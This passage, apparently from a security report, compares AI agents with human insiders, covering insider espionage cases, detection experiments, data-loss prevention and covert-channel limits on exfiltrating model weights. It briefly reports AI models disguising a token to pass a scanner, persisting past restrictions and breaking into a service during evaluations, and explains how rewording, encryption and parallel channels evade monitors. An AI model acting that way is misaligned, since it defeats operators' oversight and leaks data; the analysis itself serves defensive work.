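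Most of these systems are designed to stop outsiders from manipulating the agent, and they offer less protection if the agent's own plan is harmful. CaMeLoT, for example, treats fixed values that the planning model writes into its program as trusted. Meta says the Rule of Two is not sufficient protection against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. OpenAI's long-running model disguised a token and got past a scanner without being prompted by planted text.

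Secrecy labels can restrict even a compromised agent. In the language that Garby and colleagues designed, a fully compromised planner cannot get past the checks on sensitive tools if its plan contains no endorsements and the developers have labelled the data correctly. But the planner could still misuse any action the policy permits, as a human insider can.

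## What insider cases show about misuse of permitted access

Insider cases are the longest record of harm done with valid permissions, because people have misused permitted access for decades and organisations have used AI agents for only a few years.

*Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) examined 23 incidents involving 26 insiders in US banking and finance between 1996 and 2002. Fifteen of the incidents were frauds, four were thefts of intellectual property and four were sabotage. The researchers, from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, traced each incident back from the harm to when the insider first thought of it. They used court records, investigators' reports, news articles and interviews.

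In 20 of the 23 incidents (87%), the insiders used simple, legitimate commands. For example, two credit union employees who had permission to update customers' credit reports took money to delete bad marks from some reports and add fictitious good ones. The losses exceeded $215,000. Access enforcement allowed the changes because editing credit reports was their job. Few of the insiders needed technical skill. Only 23% held technical jobs, and the researchers found no evidence that any had scanned a system for weaknesses first.

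In 26% of incidents, the insider used someone else's account or an unattended terminal, or talked somebody into giving them access. Better identity checks might have stopped some of these, so the 87% is not the share of incidents that perfect access control would have failed to prevent. Access control also failed at a credit union that dismissed an administrator and disabled his account but forgot to cut off his remote access. He took its system down for three days.

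People outside security noticed the insider in 61% of the incidents. Customers alone accounted for 35% of incidents, while auditing and monitoring procedures caught 22%. Logs were much more useful after an incident was detected, and helped identify the culprit in 74% of incidents. Randazzo and colleagues explain that most intrusion-detection tools were not designed to notice ordinary commands from a person's own account.

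Auditors' suspicions did not always stop misuse. A currency trader who lost his bank over $600 million had written much of the software that recorded and audited his trades. The auditors still became suspicious, but they reported to the trader's supervisor and were told to stop raising concerns.

These percentages describe only known cases, which the researchers found in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files. They warn that they can't draw conclusions about other cases. The sample leaves out insiders whom nobody suspected, so it probably makes insiders look easier to catch than they are. But it may also make security staff look less effective than they are, since a company that stops a theft early has little reason to publicise it. The high share of cases detected by customers also reflects the kind of crime, because people notice money missing from their accounts but rarely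 notice that somebody has copied a file about them.

### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen worked in Soviet counterintelligence at the FBI and spied for Moscow, with long breaks, from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) calls him the most damaging spy in the bureau's history. He betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed.

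Robert Hanssen's jobs at the FBI gave him access to a great deal of secret material, and the bureau's systems gave him more than his jobs required. In New York he spent hours in an unmonitored file room reading about Soviet espionage cases that were not his. In his last period of spying he relied heavily on the FBI's computerised case files, which he could reach from a desk at the State Department. His liaison job there took a few hours a day at most, and the system let him open thousands of classified documents he had no need to read. An independent commission under William Webster, a former head of the FBI and CIA, concluded that he had reached the data "freely and without detection", according to Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002).

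The FBI's case system could record what its users searched for. But the FBI reviewed these records only after an allegation of wrongdoing, and nobody had made one against Hanssen. He repeatedly searched for his own name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The Inspector General concluded that an audit would have singled him out for investigation. A fixed rule that flagged employees who kept searching for their own address would have been enough, without any understanding of espionage.

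Another check worked at first, when FBI computer specialists found and reported that Hanssen had tried to install password-breaking software on his office computer. He said he had wanted to connect a colour printer. The security manager took no action, and nobody recorded the incident in Hanssen's personnel or security file.

The FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer before it identified Hanssen in late 2000 from information it received about a Russian mole. The search was harder because the FBI often could not establish who had had access to an operation the Russians knew about. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser, but the supervisor dismissed his concerns.

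Hanssen's case is therefore stronger evidence about neglected controls than about the limits of good ones. But it is also evidence against relying on trust once someone has access.

### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden worked as a contract systems administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) found that he began mass downloads in July 2012 and removed more than 1.5 million classified documents.

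Part of Snowden's job was to move large numbers of files between servers. The committee says this is why the volume of data he copied (*v* in the earlier notation) set off no alerts for abnormal network traffic. A fellow administrator did notice that Snowden's personal storage was unusually full and asked what he was doing, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

Some of Snowden's actions exceeded his permissions. The committee says he obtained colleagues' credentials by misleading them and used his administrator privileges to search their personal drives, which his job did not require. Tighter privileges could have prevented some of this, but they would have helped less against the copying between servers, because somebody had to do that work.

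In May 2013 Snowden told his employer, Booz Allen Hamilton, that he needed medical leave, and flew to Hong Kong. The company began looking for him on 3 June, when he failed to return. It reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day *The Guardian* published its first story based on his documents. He named himself as the source on 9 June. According to the House Intelligence Committee, no technical control had exposed him before then, and some of the security improvements the NSA planned afterwards were still unfinished in August 2016.

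The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. It also rejected his claim to be a whistleblower. The alerts could not have helped settle that dispute, because a whistleblower, a spy or an administrator doing his job could have made the same transfers.

### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord and later pleaded guilty. He had access to a top-secret network to maintain it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) points out that maintenance staff need access to the system but not to the intelligence on it. The network did not separate the two, so Teixeira could read the intelligence.

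A separate "need to know" rule allowed staff to read only what their duties required. Enforcement depended on people, some of whom believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything they could find. The unit also had no controls to monitor printing, and at night its members could spend hours alone in parts of the building.

Colleagues noticed Teixeira's behaviour on four occasions between the summer of 2022 and January 2023. They saw him reading intelligence and, once, copying something onto a note. At a briefing he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others with information he should not have had. Supervisors ordered him to stop, but three people who knew they had to inform security officials deliberately withheld the details from them. The Inspector General estimates that a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months.

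The FBI found Teixeira after the documents had spread across the internet. Lueckenhoff (2023) describes the investigation in *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint*. On 10 April 2023 the FBI interviewed another member of the chat group, who described a man called Jack in the Air National Guard. Two days later Discord supplied billing records with Teixeira's name and address, and the FBI arrested him the next day.

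Government logs supporting the case showed that Teixeira had opened one of the leaked documents about a day before another user reposted the information. They also showed that he searched classified reporting for the word "leak" on 6 April, around the time of the first news stories. As with Hanssen, the evidence was in the logs, but nothing in the affidavit suggests that anyone acted on it before the leak became public.

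### A detection experiment on real workplace records

In all three cases, software might have found the warning signs in time. The US defence research agency DARPA funded a programme to test this on the records of a real organisation with about 5,500 computer users. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the results. Monitoring software on each workstation recorded about 1,000 actions per person per day, covering logins, file use, emails, instant messages, printing and web browsing.

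Real insider attacks are too rare to test a detector on, so a separate team led by CERT created scenarios based on past cases. It added the invented actions to the records of real employees whose normal work fit the role. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspired to steal intellectual property and start their own company. The added activity affected about 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days, where a user-day is one person's activity on one day. The researchers learned which users' records had been altered only after producing their results.

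They computed over 100 features for each user, such as the number of print jobs and the share of file activity that involved removable drives. A content-agnostic system could record most of these. The team then ran 484 experiments on data from September and October 2012. Three of its detectors show how much the results varied:

- The *unusual-day detector* learned how a person's activities normally went together. It created artificial records in which each feature varied independently of the others, and trained a classifier to tell these from real ones. Days that resembled the artificial records counted as suspicious.
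- The *conspiracy detector* looked for someone recruiting others to steal intellectual property. It combined a person's file activity with that of the people they messaged, and also counted certain phrases in the messages.
- The *file detector* looked for unusual use of files and removable drives.

Each detector ranked user-days from most to least suspicious. The table shows how many of the planted days (98 in September and 44 in October) were near the top of each ranking. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen planted day above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5.

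| Detector and month | AUC | In top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unusual-day, September | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Unusual-day, October | 0.979 | 2 | 5 | 37 |
| Conspiracy, September | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |
| Conspiracy, October | 0.789 | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| File, September | 0.881 | 0 | 17 | 54 |
| File, October | 0.874 | 0 | 2 | 31 |

Despite a near-perfect AUC of 0.979, only two of October's 44 planted days reached the top 50. Staff would have had to review 5,000 user-days to find 37 of them, or about 134 ordinary days for each planted one. In September, the conspiracy detector had a much lower AUC but would have been more useful to an investigator, because it put 43 planted days in the top 500, with about 11 ordinary days for each.

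That success was partly luck, because the planted plot closely resembled the one the detector was built to find. The detector still missed 33 of September's planted days because they did not fit its assumptions. Another detector, based on web activity, did slightly worse than chance that month because the planted thieves made little use of the web. Senator and colleagues described their system as "not yet ready for deployment" and called for more tests with different kinds of insider.

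Four years later, Goldberg, Young and colleagues published *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, which covered 16 months of data from the same source, with 54 planted cases across 28 scenarios. They combined the rankings of many detectors into one list, which performed within 5% of the best single detector, though they could identify that detector only afterwards. This is progress, because an organisation does not know beforehand which crime its next insider will commit.

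But neither experiment could measure a true false-alarm rate. Senator and colleagues treated all the real employees as innocent, which was reasonable given how rare malicious insiders are, but if one of them was stealing, a correct alarm about that person would have counted as a false one. The experiments also could not show whether an insider who knew about the detectors would have behaved differently.

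### Why most alarms are false

Detectors flag long lists of innocent days because harmful days are rare. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of harmful sessions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Staff would get about 111 false alarms for each true one.

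In general, if a fraction *r* of sessions is harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

*false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − r) / (d × r)*

Catching more of the harmful sessions barely helps, because even a detector that caught all of them would raise about 100 false alarms for each true one. To get one false alarm per true alarm, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%. How far the rate can be cut depends on how much the records of harmful and ordinary sessions differ (see the detection limit in the previous section).

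The base rate matters just as much. Harmful days in DARPA's experiment were about eight times as common as harmful sessions in this example. At the experiment's rate, the same detector would raise about 14 false alarms for each true one. A detector tested on a sample with many planted attacks will therefore seem more practical than it would be in ordinary use.

False alarms take time to investigate. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, staff would spend almost 19 hours for each harmful session they found. False alarms can also hurt innocent people. After Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Russia, was arrested in 1994, some FBI managers proposed random lie-detector tests. The bureau's leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives. Hanssen never took such a test, but the worry was reasonable because nearly everyone at the bureau was loyal.

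The usual remedy is to check in stages. Suppose a second, independent check examines only the flagged sessions, and again catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, which staff could manage. Goldberg and colleagues designed their system as the first stage of such a process. In practice the second check would probably do worse, because an innocent session that triggers one check is likely to trigger another. The second check also needs information the first lacked, such as what the person had been asked to do.

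### How far the comparison with agents holds

For access control, the most important similarity between agents and insiders is that both start with valid permissions. Teixeira's case closely parallels that of an agent that administers a system and can therefore read everything on it. The clerks in the banking incidents did harm without special skill, so a capable agent with the same permissions could do at least as much harm.

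Some differences between agents and employees favour the operator. Hanssen carried paper out of the building, and the FBI could not reconstruct who had seen what. An agent acts only through its runtime, which can record every request and result. Operators can also give an agent much narrower access. An employee who had to apply for each file would get little done, but software can give an agent access to one file for one task and then withdraw that access. An agent could have done Teixeira's maintenance work without permission to open the intelligence, if the network could separate maintenance access from access to the intelligence itself.

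Operators can also rerun an agent, which they can't do with a person. This would help with the problem Goldberg and colleagues could not solve, because repeated runs can give some idea of how often a type of session turns harmful.

Complete logs are useful only if somebody reads them in time. The FBI had an audit system but did not use it, and OpenAI was not running its monitors on the evaluations from which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

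Other differences favour the agent. The prospect of punishment can deter people. Hanssen told his debriefers that if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, "I would never have done it". He considered financial disclosure the measure most likely to have deterred him. An agent has no bank account to inspect and no career or liberty to lose. Training can make a model more likely to respect restrictions, but OpenAI's long-running model often kept trying after a restriction blocked it.

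People close to an insider can also notice warning signs. In 85% of the banking incidents, somebody other than the insider knew at least part of the plan, and colleagues or relatives noticed something odd about Hanssen, Snowden and Teixeira. An agent has no private life in which others could notice such signs. Customers may still notice a wrong payment or a corrupted record, but a silent leak may produce no complaint. An operator who replaces employees with agents therefore loses a source of warnings, and has to make up for it with action monitoring or with people who check the work.

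Agents also act faster than human insiders. Snowden's mass downloads began about ten months before he left for Hong Kong, and Teixeira's leak went on for more than a year. Goldberg and colleagues cite a CERT finding that two-thirds of known insider plots develop in less than a month. A weekly audit would still have several chances to catch a plot that took a month, but in a case like Anthropic's phishing exercise it would only discover the loss afterwards.

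Finally, agents can run in much larger numbers than employees. If the organisation in DARPA's experiment had one session per employee per day, the detector in the calculation above would raise about 55 false alarms a day. A company that ran a million agent sessions a day would get about 10,000, which only automated reviewers could check.

The calculation also assumes that harmful sessions are scattered at random. This is roughly true of employees, who have different motives and rarely turn against their employer together, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses. The prompt in Anthropic's exercise worked almost every time, so an attacker who planted it where thousands of agents would follow it could make most of their sessions harmful on the same day. A monitor that compared sessions might spot such a cluster more easily than it would spot a lone insider, and a single fix could protect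 every copy. But the monitor would have to raise the alarm before most of the harmful sessions had finished.

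## What data-loss prevention catches and misses

The insiders in these cases mostly took documents that their accounts let them open. Organisations use data-loss prevention (DLP) to catch such thefts as the data leaves, because it examines the data as well as the sender's permissions. But DLP recognises sensitive data by features such as the format of a number or the wording of a page, and can miss it if those features change beforehand.

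### Four ways to recognise sensitive data

The simplest method looks for a fixed pattern. A payment card number, for example, has a set length and ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so software can find one in any document without needing the cardholder's details. About one in ten random numbers of the same length also passes this check. A wholesaler with 50,000 order numbers of that length would have about 5,000 that could be mistaken for card numbers, unless the rule also required other evidence, such as the word "expiry" nearby. Fixed patterns also work well for access keys, many of which have a standard format. They fail when a value no longer fits the pattern, as when OpenAI's long-running model disguised a token.

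Exact data matching avoids many false alarms by looking only for values in the organisation's own database, such as its customers' account numbers. A Guide to Cloud, a study site for Microsoft's certification exams, explains that Microsoft's version first converts each value to a hash, a code that is always the same for the same value. Only the hashes go to Microsoft's cloud, so the organisation can protect its customers' details without handing them over. The method misses information worked out from the database. A customer's total debt may be more sensitive than any single invoice, but if no record contains the total, the software has nothing to compare it with.

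Fingerprinting recognises documents by their wording. Microsoft's *Detect sensitive information documents using Document Fingerprinting* explains that the software identifies the word pattern in an uploaded document, then looks for it in outgoing files. This works especially well for standard forms, because a company can upload a blank credit application and the software will recognise completed ones. Skyhigh Security's *About Enhanced Index Document Matching (IDM) Fingerprints* describes a version for free text that can also detect part of a document, and the customer chooses what percentage has to match.

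A simple model shows why rewording weakens a fingerprint. Suppose that the fingerprint consists of every run of *k* consecutive words, and that an edit changes each word with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected share of runs that survive is

*(1 − p)ᵏ*

If fingerprinting compares runs of five words, changing 10% of the words at random leaves about 59% of the runs intact, and changing half leaves about 3%. Real edits tend to cluster, which leaves more runs intact, and products differ in what they count. Microsoft notes that even a new footer or file format can prevent a 100% match, and recommends partial matching for modified documents. But a lower threshold also flags harmless documents that share standard wording, such as contract clauses. Fingerprinting also needs readable text. According to Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting*, it does not detect sensitive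 information in password-protected files or files containing only images.

Labels record a decision that a file is confidential, so the scanner does not have to work this out from the contents. They can protect a strategy memo that no pattern would match, but a label will be wrong if the decision behind it was wrong. When Microsoft's products use fingerprints to label files automatically, a document that the fingerprint misses may also go unlabelled. And when someone writes the contents of a labelled file into a new one, the new file has no label unless other software adds it.

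According to *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), commercial DLP systems use pattern matching, machine-learning classifiers and cloud-based analysis. A classifier can recognise a contract it has never seen before, but identifying the document type does not determine whether the recipient should have it.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him the access to confidential information about its AI data centres that his job required. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google's DLP system monitored and logged certain transfers, but the way Ding copied the documents removed information that its scanner relied on. According to testimony from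 a member of Google's security team, reported by The Wire China, this information included the authors' identifiers and the internal folder a document came from.

The scanner therefore relied partly on context, which copying can remove without changing the text. The volume of traffic may help explain this reliance. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads from company devices each day. If a text scanner wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them, staff would get 600 false alarms a day, which would take 100 hours to review at ten minutes each.

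In early December 2023, Google did notice a later upload, of 66 files to another of Ding's personal accounts. Some of the files contained information about employees, and investigators worried that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. Ding said he had wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. The investigator closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads, although Google had logs of them.

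Ding was in China during that interview, while a colleague was scanning Ding's badge at the office in California. Google had a rule that compared the location of an employee's badge with that of their network connection, but The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag the discrepancy. At the end of December, Google learned from an outside tip that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. It then searched his network history and found the uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

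In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 stolen pages containing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). In October, while Ding was appealing, the US State Department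 sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

His lawyers had argued that the files were personal notes to help him remember his work, and he had taken notes since his first day at Google. The jury was not persuaded, but it had evidence of his startup and his lies to his employer, which would not have been available to a scanner that examined only the files.

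### Xiaoqing Zheng and General Electric

Xiaoqing Zheng designed turbine seals at General Electric (GE) while building up two businesses in China that worked on similar technology. The Department of Justice's *Former GE Engineer and Chinese Businessman Charged with Economic Espionage* lists design models, engineering drawings and material specifications among the stolen files. Zheng encrypted files, hid them inside ordinary-looking pictures and emailed them to his personal account, so a scanner that matched text would presumably have missed them.

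The FBI came across Zheng in November 2017 during an unrelated investigation, according to the appeal court's judgment, *United States v. Zheng* (Nardini, 2024). The FBI learned that he had given a talk on turbines at a university in Nanjing, and it told GE. The company then found more than 400 encrypted files on his work computer. Its director of cyber security testified that he had never before seen an employee encrypt files on a GE computer.

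GE then installed software that recorded Zheng's screen when certain triggers occurred, including his use of the encryption program. About three weeks later, it recorded him hiding 40 files in a picture of a sunrise, which he emailed to himself. A jury convicted him in 2022 of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage* reports that he received 24 months in prison. The appeal court upheld the conviction and sentence in August 2024.

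GE's trigger worked without reading the files. It could single Zheng out because his colleagues did not encrypt theirs. The same rule would be much less useful for monitoring a programming agent that handles compressed archives, compiled programs and encrypted data every day.

In both cases, a talk in China led to the thief's exposure. Like the banking study, published prosecutions tend to leave out thefts that a company stopped early. But these two show that large technology companies could lose valuable files for months without realising it.

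### Few independent measurements

Prosecutions cannot show how often DLP works, and independent tests of commercial products are hard to find. Most public information comes from vendors, who mainly explain how their methods work. Outsiders also have few good open-source products to test. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* names two, OpenDLP and MyDLP, which rely only on fixed patterns and have not been actively maintained since 2015 and 2016, respectively.

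A single accuracy figure would have limited value anyway, because a product's accuracy depends on the customer's documents and settings. Microsoft advises customers to adjust confidence levels using real results, to balance missed data against false alarms. Buyers need to test a product on their own data, including data that their agents have rewritten.

Research on related software suggests that rewording text can help it get past pattern matching. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) found that when attacks on an AI application were paraphrased, the share blocked by a fixed-pattern filter fell by 15 to 25 percentage points.

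Plagiarism checkers are closer to document fingerprinting, since they also look for known text in altered documents. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes a test of two checkers on text that older paraphrasing tools had rewritten. Turnitin matched 31% to 74% of the text to existing sources, depending on the paraphrasing tool and its settings. PlagScan matched much less. Some matches were random, so these figures somewhat overstate how much copied text the checkers found.

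The privacy paper *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) measures the risk that someone could trace an anonymised document to its original by searching for distinctive phrases. After a newer, small AI model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote the documents without instructions about which phrases to change, the risk score was 0.60 for European court cases and 0.49 for Wikipedia biographies. The rewritten versions scored at least 0.97 for similarity in meaning.

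Both tests suggest that simple rewording makes matching less effective but does not prevent it, so fingerprints may still catch some text an agent has reworded. But neither study tested a DLP product, and the people who wrote the documents were not trying to evade one. The results also concern whole documents or long passages, while an agent may disclose a secret in a single sentence. In the plagiarism test, longer copied passages were easier to identify.

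### When rewriting is the agent's job

An agent can cause such a leak without any harmful aim, because much of its ordinary work is changing the form of information. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads an internal memo about the lowest price the company would accept. While writing the customer's report, it helpfully adds roughly how much room there is to negotiate. That sentence reveals the memo's most valuable fact but uses hardly any of its wording, and the new email has no confidential label.

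What the software can match depends on the task. A summary may repeat an account number exactly while rewording everything around it. A translation usually keeps names and figures but replaces most of the words that a fingerprint depends on. If the company asks a programming agent to build a pricing tool, the agent may turn the memo's discount rules into a short program that contains the whole pricing policy and almost none of the original text.

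Employees also summarise and translate, but they often share a long document by attaching it, because rewriting it would take hours. An agent can rewrite it in minutes, and most of what it sends is newly written text anyway. If a company moves work from employees to agents, DLP alerts could fall even if the same amount of sensitive information leaves.

The company could lower the matching threshold, but that would cause more false alarms. It could also track labels, as the information-flow systems described earlier do, which would catch the pricing sentence but could again block legitimate reports.

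DLP could instead use a language model to look for sensitive meaning, and some vendors already sell products that do. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* points out that cloud versions require customers to upload the documents they want to protect, and presents a model that runs on the customer's own computer. Such a model might detect that the sentence reveals a pricing limit. But to decide whether the agent should send it, the model would also need information about what the company had agreed to tell this customer.

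### The reply that DLP is for accidents

Defenders of DLP can reply that thieves like Ding and Zheng are the wrong test. Under Gartner's narrow definition, quoted earlier, DLP is for accidental leaks. Someone who attaches the wrong spreadsheet has no reason to disguise it, so its patterns, wording and label are usually intact. Stopping even a modest share of such mistakes could justify the software.

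Google noticed the upload of 66 files to a personal account and questioned the sender within days, which offers some support for this reply. But this is only one incident, and the sender was a thief who had already taken far more. Neither the incident nor vendors' descriptions of the software's purpose can show how many accidents DLP prevents.

The argument also applies to agents when they copy information exactly. If an agent carelessly pastes an access key into a public post or sends a customer's account number to the wrong address, a scanner can find the pattern. The argument is weaker when agents put information into their own words. An employee's accidental leak is usually an unaltered file, but an agent that reveals the pricing memo by mistake will probably paraphrase it.

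## How much can leak through covert and rate-limited channels

DLP software has to recognise sensitive data, which is difficult once an agent has reworded it. An operator can instead limit how much data gets out, whatever it contains. The limit applies equally to a copied file, a translation and an encrypted archive, because all of them take up space. But some information will still leave, and people disagree about whether an operator can keep the amount small enough to be harmless.

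How well a rate limit protects a secret depends largely on the secret's size. The weights of a large AI model, which are the numbers it learns in training, can fill about a terabyte, while an encryption key may be only 256 bits long. The weights are about 30 billion times larger, so a limit that would delay their theft for thousands of years might delay the theft of the key for a few seconds.

### Storage and timing channels

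A limit on network traffic does not restrict covert channels inside a computer, which carry information although nobody meant them to. Lampson put storage in a separate category, but later researchers counted both storage and timing channels as covert, according to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*. In a storage channel, one program changes something on the system and another detects the change. In a timing channel, the second program gets information from how long an operation takes.

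Millen first heard of storage channels from the designer of an experimental secure operating system at MITRE, a US research organisation. Millen had just formally proved that the system obeyed the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard set of rules for keeping classified data from people without clearance. The designer explained that a program with access to secrets could still signal to one without access by using up the disk quota. The proof did not rule this out because the rules covered access to data but not side effects such as a full disk.

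The Purdue University lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* describe a method for finding covert channels. Designers draw up a table with a row for each resource and a column for each basic operation, then mark which operations can change the resource and which can read it. A storage channel exists if a program with access to secrets can change an attribute of a shared resource and a program without that access can detect the change. A timing channel also requires both programs to share a time reference. Millen says people preferred this method to automated tools, which analysed formal specifications that few programmers wanted to write. But the table can only reveal channels through resources that someone has listed.

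Closing a known covert channel may reduce performance more than the added security justifies. Steven Lipner examined this trade-off in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), two years after Lampson's note. As Purdue University summarises the paper, designers can close storage channels with little loss of efficiency, although identifying every object that can store information is difficult. Closing timing channels would require giving each program a virtual clock that depended only on that program's activity. Lipner was unsure that this was possible, because users also have a sense of time from outside the system. He concluded that closing these channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", and that it might be impossible where programs share physical hardware.

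Lipner's view that legitimate channels are easy to close holds for the bill in Lampson's example but not for an agent's report. Lipner's finding about timing has held up better, since cloud companies still run many customers' programs on the same processors to save money.

### Rates the US government would tolerate

If operators cannot afford to close every covert channel, they need to decide how much leakage to accept. The US Department of Defense offered an answer in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, which graded computer systems by how well they protected classified data. Developers had to search for covert storage channels to reach class B2 and for timing channels to reach the stricter class B3. The book also gave some guidance on rates:

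| Rate of the channel | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | The rate is high |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most environments |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit use of the channel, wherever possible |

Millen says the book treated 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. By 1999, when he wrote, researchers knew of hardware channels that carried thousands of bits per second and were almost unavoidable. He also doubted that the lower rates were safe. He thought an organisation's most valuable information was probably a 512-bit encryption key, and asked how long it would stay secret "even at one bit per second", a rate that would leak the whole key in less than nine minutes.

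The total leak also depends on how long the channel stays open. At one bit per second, a sandbox that exists for ten minutes can leak at most 600 bits. An agent that runs for a year could leak about four megabytes through the same channel, enough for a large collection of documents. Operators of long-running agents therefore need to limit the total as well as the rate, or restart the sandbox often and make sure nothing secret survives the restart.

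### The capacity of a simple channel

Information theory provides a way to calculate how much a channel can carry. Suppose that the sender can put some shared resource into either of two states, and that the receiver checks it once in every time slot of *t* seconds. Without errors, each slot would carry one bit. If the receiver misreads a state with probability *p*, the capacity in bits per second is

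*C = (1 − H(p)) / t*

where

*H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

*H(p)* measures how uncertain the receiver remains about each bit after reading it. It is 0 if the receiver never makes a mistake. If half the readings are wrong, *H(p)* is 1 and the capacity is 0, because the readings are no better than random guesses.

With slots of 10 milliseconds and an error rate of 10%, *H(p)* is about 0.469 and the capacity is about 53 bits per second. The table compares this rate with two of the Orange Book's thresholds. It assumes a page of 3,000 characters and a one-megabyte list of 10,000 customers.

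| Secret | At 0.1 bits/s | At 1 bit/s | At 53 bits/s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 256-bit key | 43 minutes | 4 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Page of text | 3 days | 7 hours | 8 minutes |
| Customer list | 2.5 years | 3 months | 42 hours |
| One terabyte of model weights | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 4,800 years |

These times are rough. Capacity is an upper limit that a sender can approach only by adding error correction to long messages, so a short key would take somewhat longer than the table suggests. The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. But a resource with more than two distinguishable states could carry more in each slot, and a sender might use several channels at once.

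The formula also helps explain why defences against timing channels are so burdensome. Fuzzy time, a defence that Millen describes, makes the computer's clock slightly and randomly wrong, which raises the receiver's error rate. But the error rate has to come very close to 50% before the channel is useless. Even if the receiver misread 45% of the states in the example, the capacity would still be about 0.7 bits per second, and the key would leak in about six minutes.

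Another defence adds a delay to every request a program makes to the operating system. Millen notes that a long enough delay can bring the rate as low as the operator likes. Suppose each signal requires one such request, and the operator adds enough delay to lengthen the slots from 10 milliseconds to one second. A legitimate program that made 10,000 requests would take almost three hours longer to run, and the key would still leak in about eight minutes.

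Millen also mentions a design by Proctor and Neumann for a shared disk server with no covert channels. Nobody built it, and he half-jokingly blames sponsors who preferred to believe that it couldn't be done.

### Slowing the theft of model weights

The calculation is much more favorable for AI companies that want to protect their model weights. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced egress limits, which restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Security systems can also block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic called these controls preliminary. It expected eventually to set rates so low that even a thief who had taken over much of the company's systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being caught.

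To set such a limit, the company can start from the time it needs to notice a theft. If the weights take up *S* bits and the company needs *D* seconds to detect and stop the transfer, the limit *R* has to satisfy

*R < S / D*

For one terabyte and a detection time of 30 days, the rate limit *R* is about three million bits per second. That allows a great deal of text through, so a team could still do useful work. Protecting a 256-bit key for the same 30 days would require a limit of one bit every 2.8 hours, and hardly any agent could work at that rate.

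Thieves might shorten the transfer by storing the weights at lower precision, which can cut the size to a quarter with only a modest loss of quality. The 30 days would then shrink to about a week. They might also use many connections at once. If each of 100 servers had its own limit of three million bits per second, a thief who controlled all of them could remove the terabyte in about seven hours. The company therefore has to limit the total that leaves the protected area and add up small transfers over weeks.

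Where the company enforces the limit also matters. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, recommends physical limits on bandwidth between the outside world and the devices or networks that hold weights. A thief who takes over the software that enforces a limit can switch the limit off, but cannot make a slow cable carry more data. The egress filter inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine can be switched off in this way.

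A physical limit on the speed of a network connection doesn't stop people from moving data in other ways, such as carrying a disk out of the building. The RAND report covers 38 ways to attack model weights, and a slow connection prevents only some of them.

### Counting only what the sender can choose

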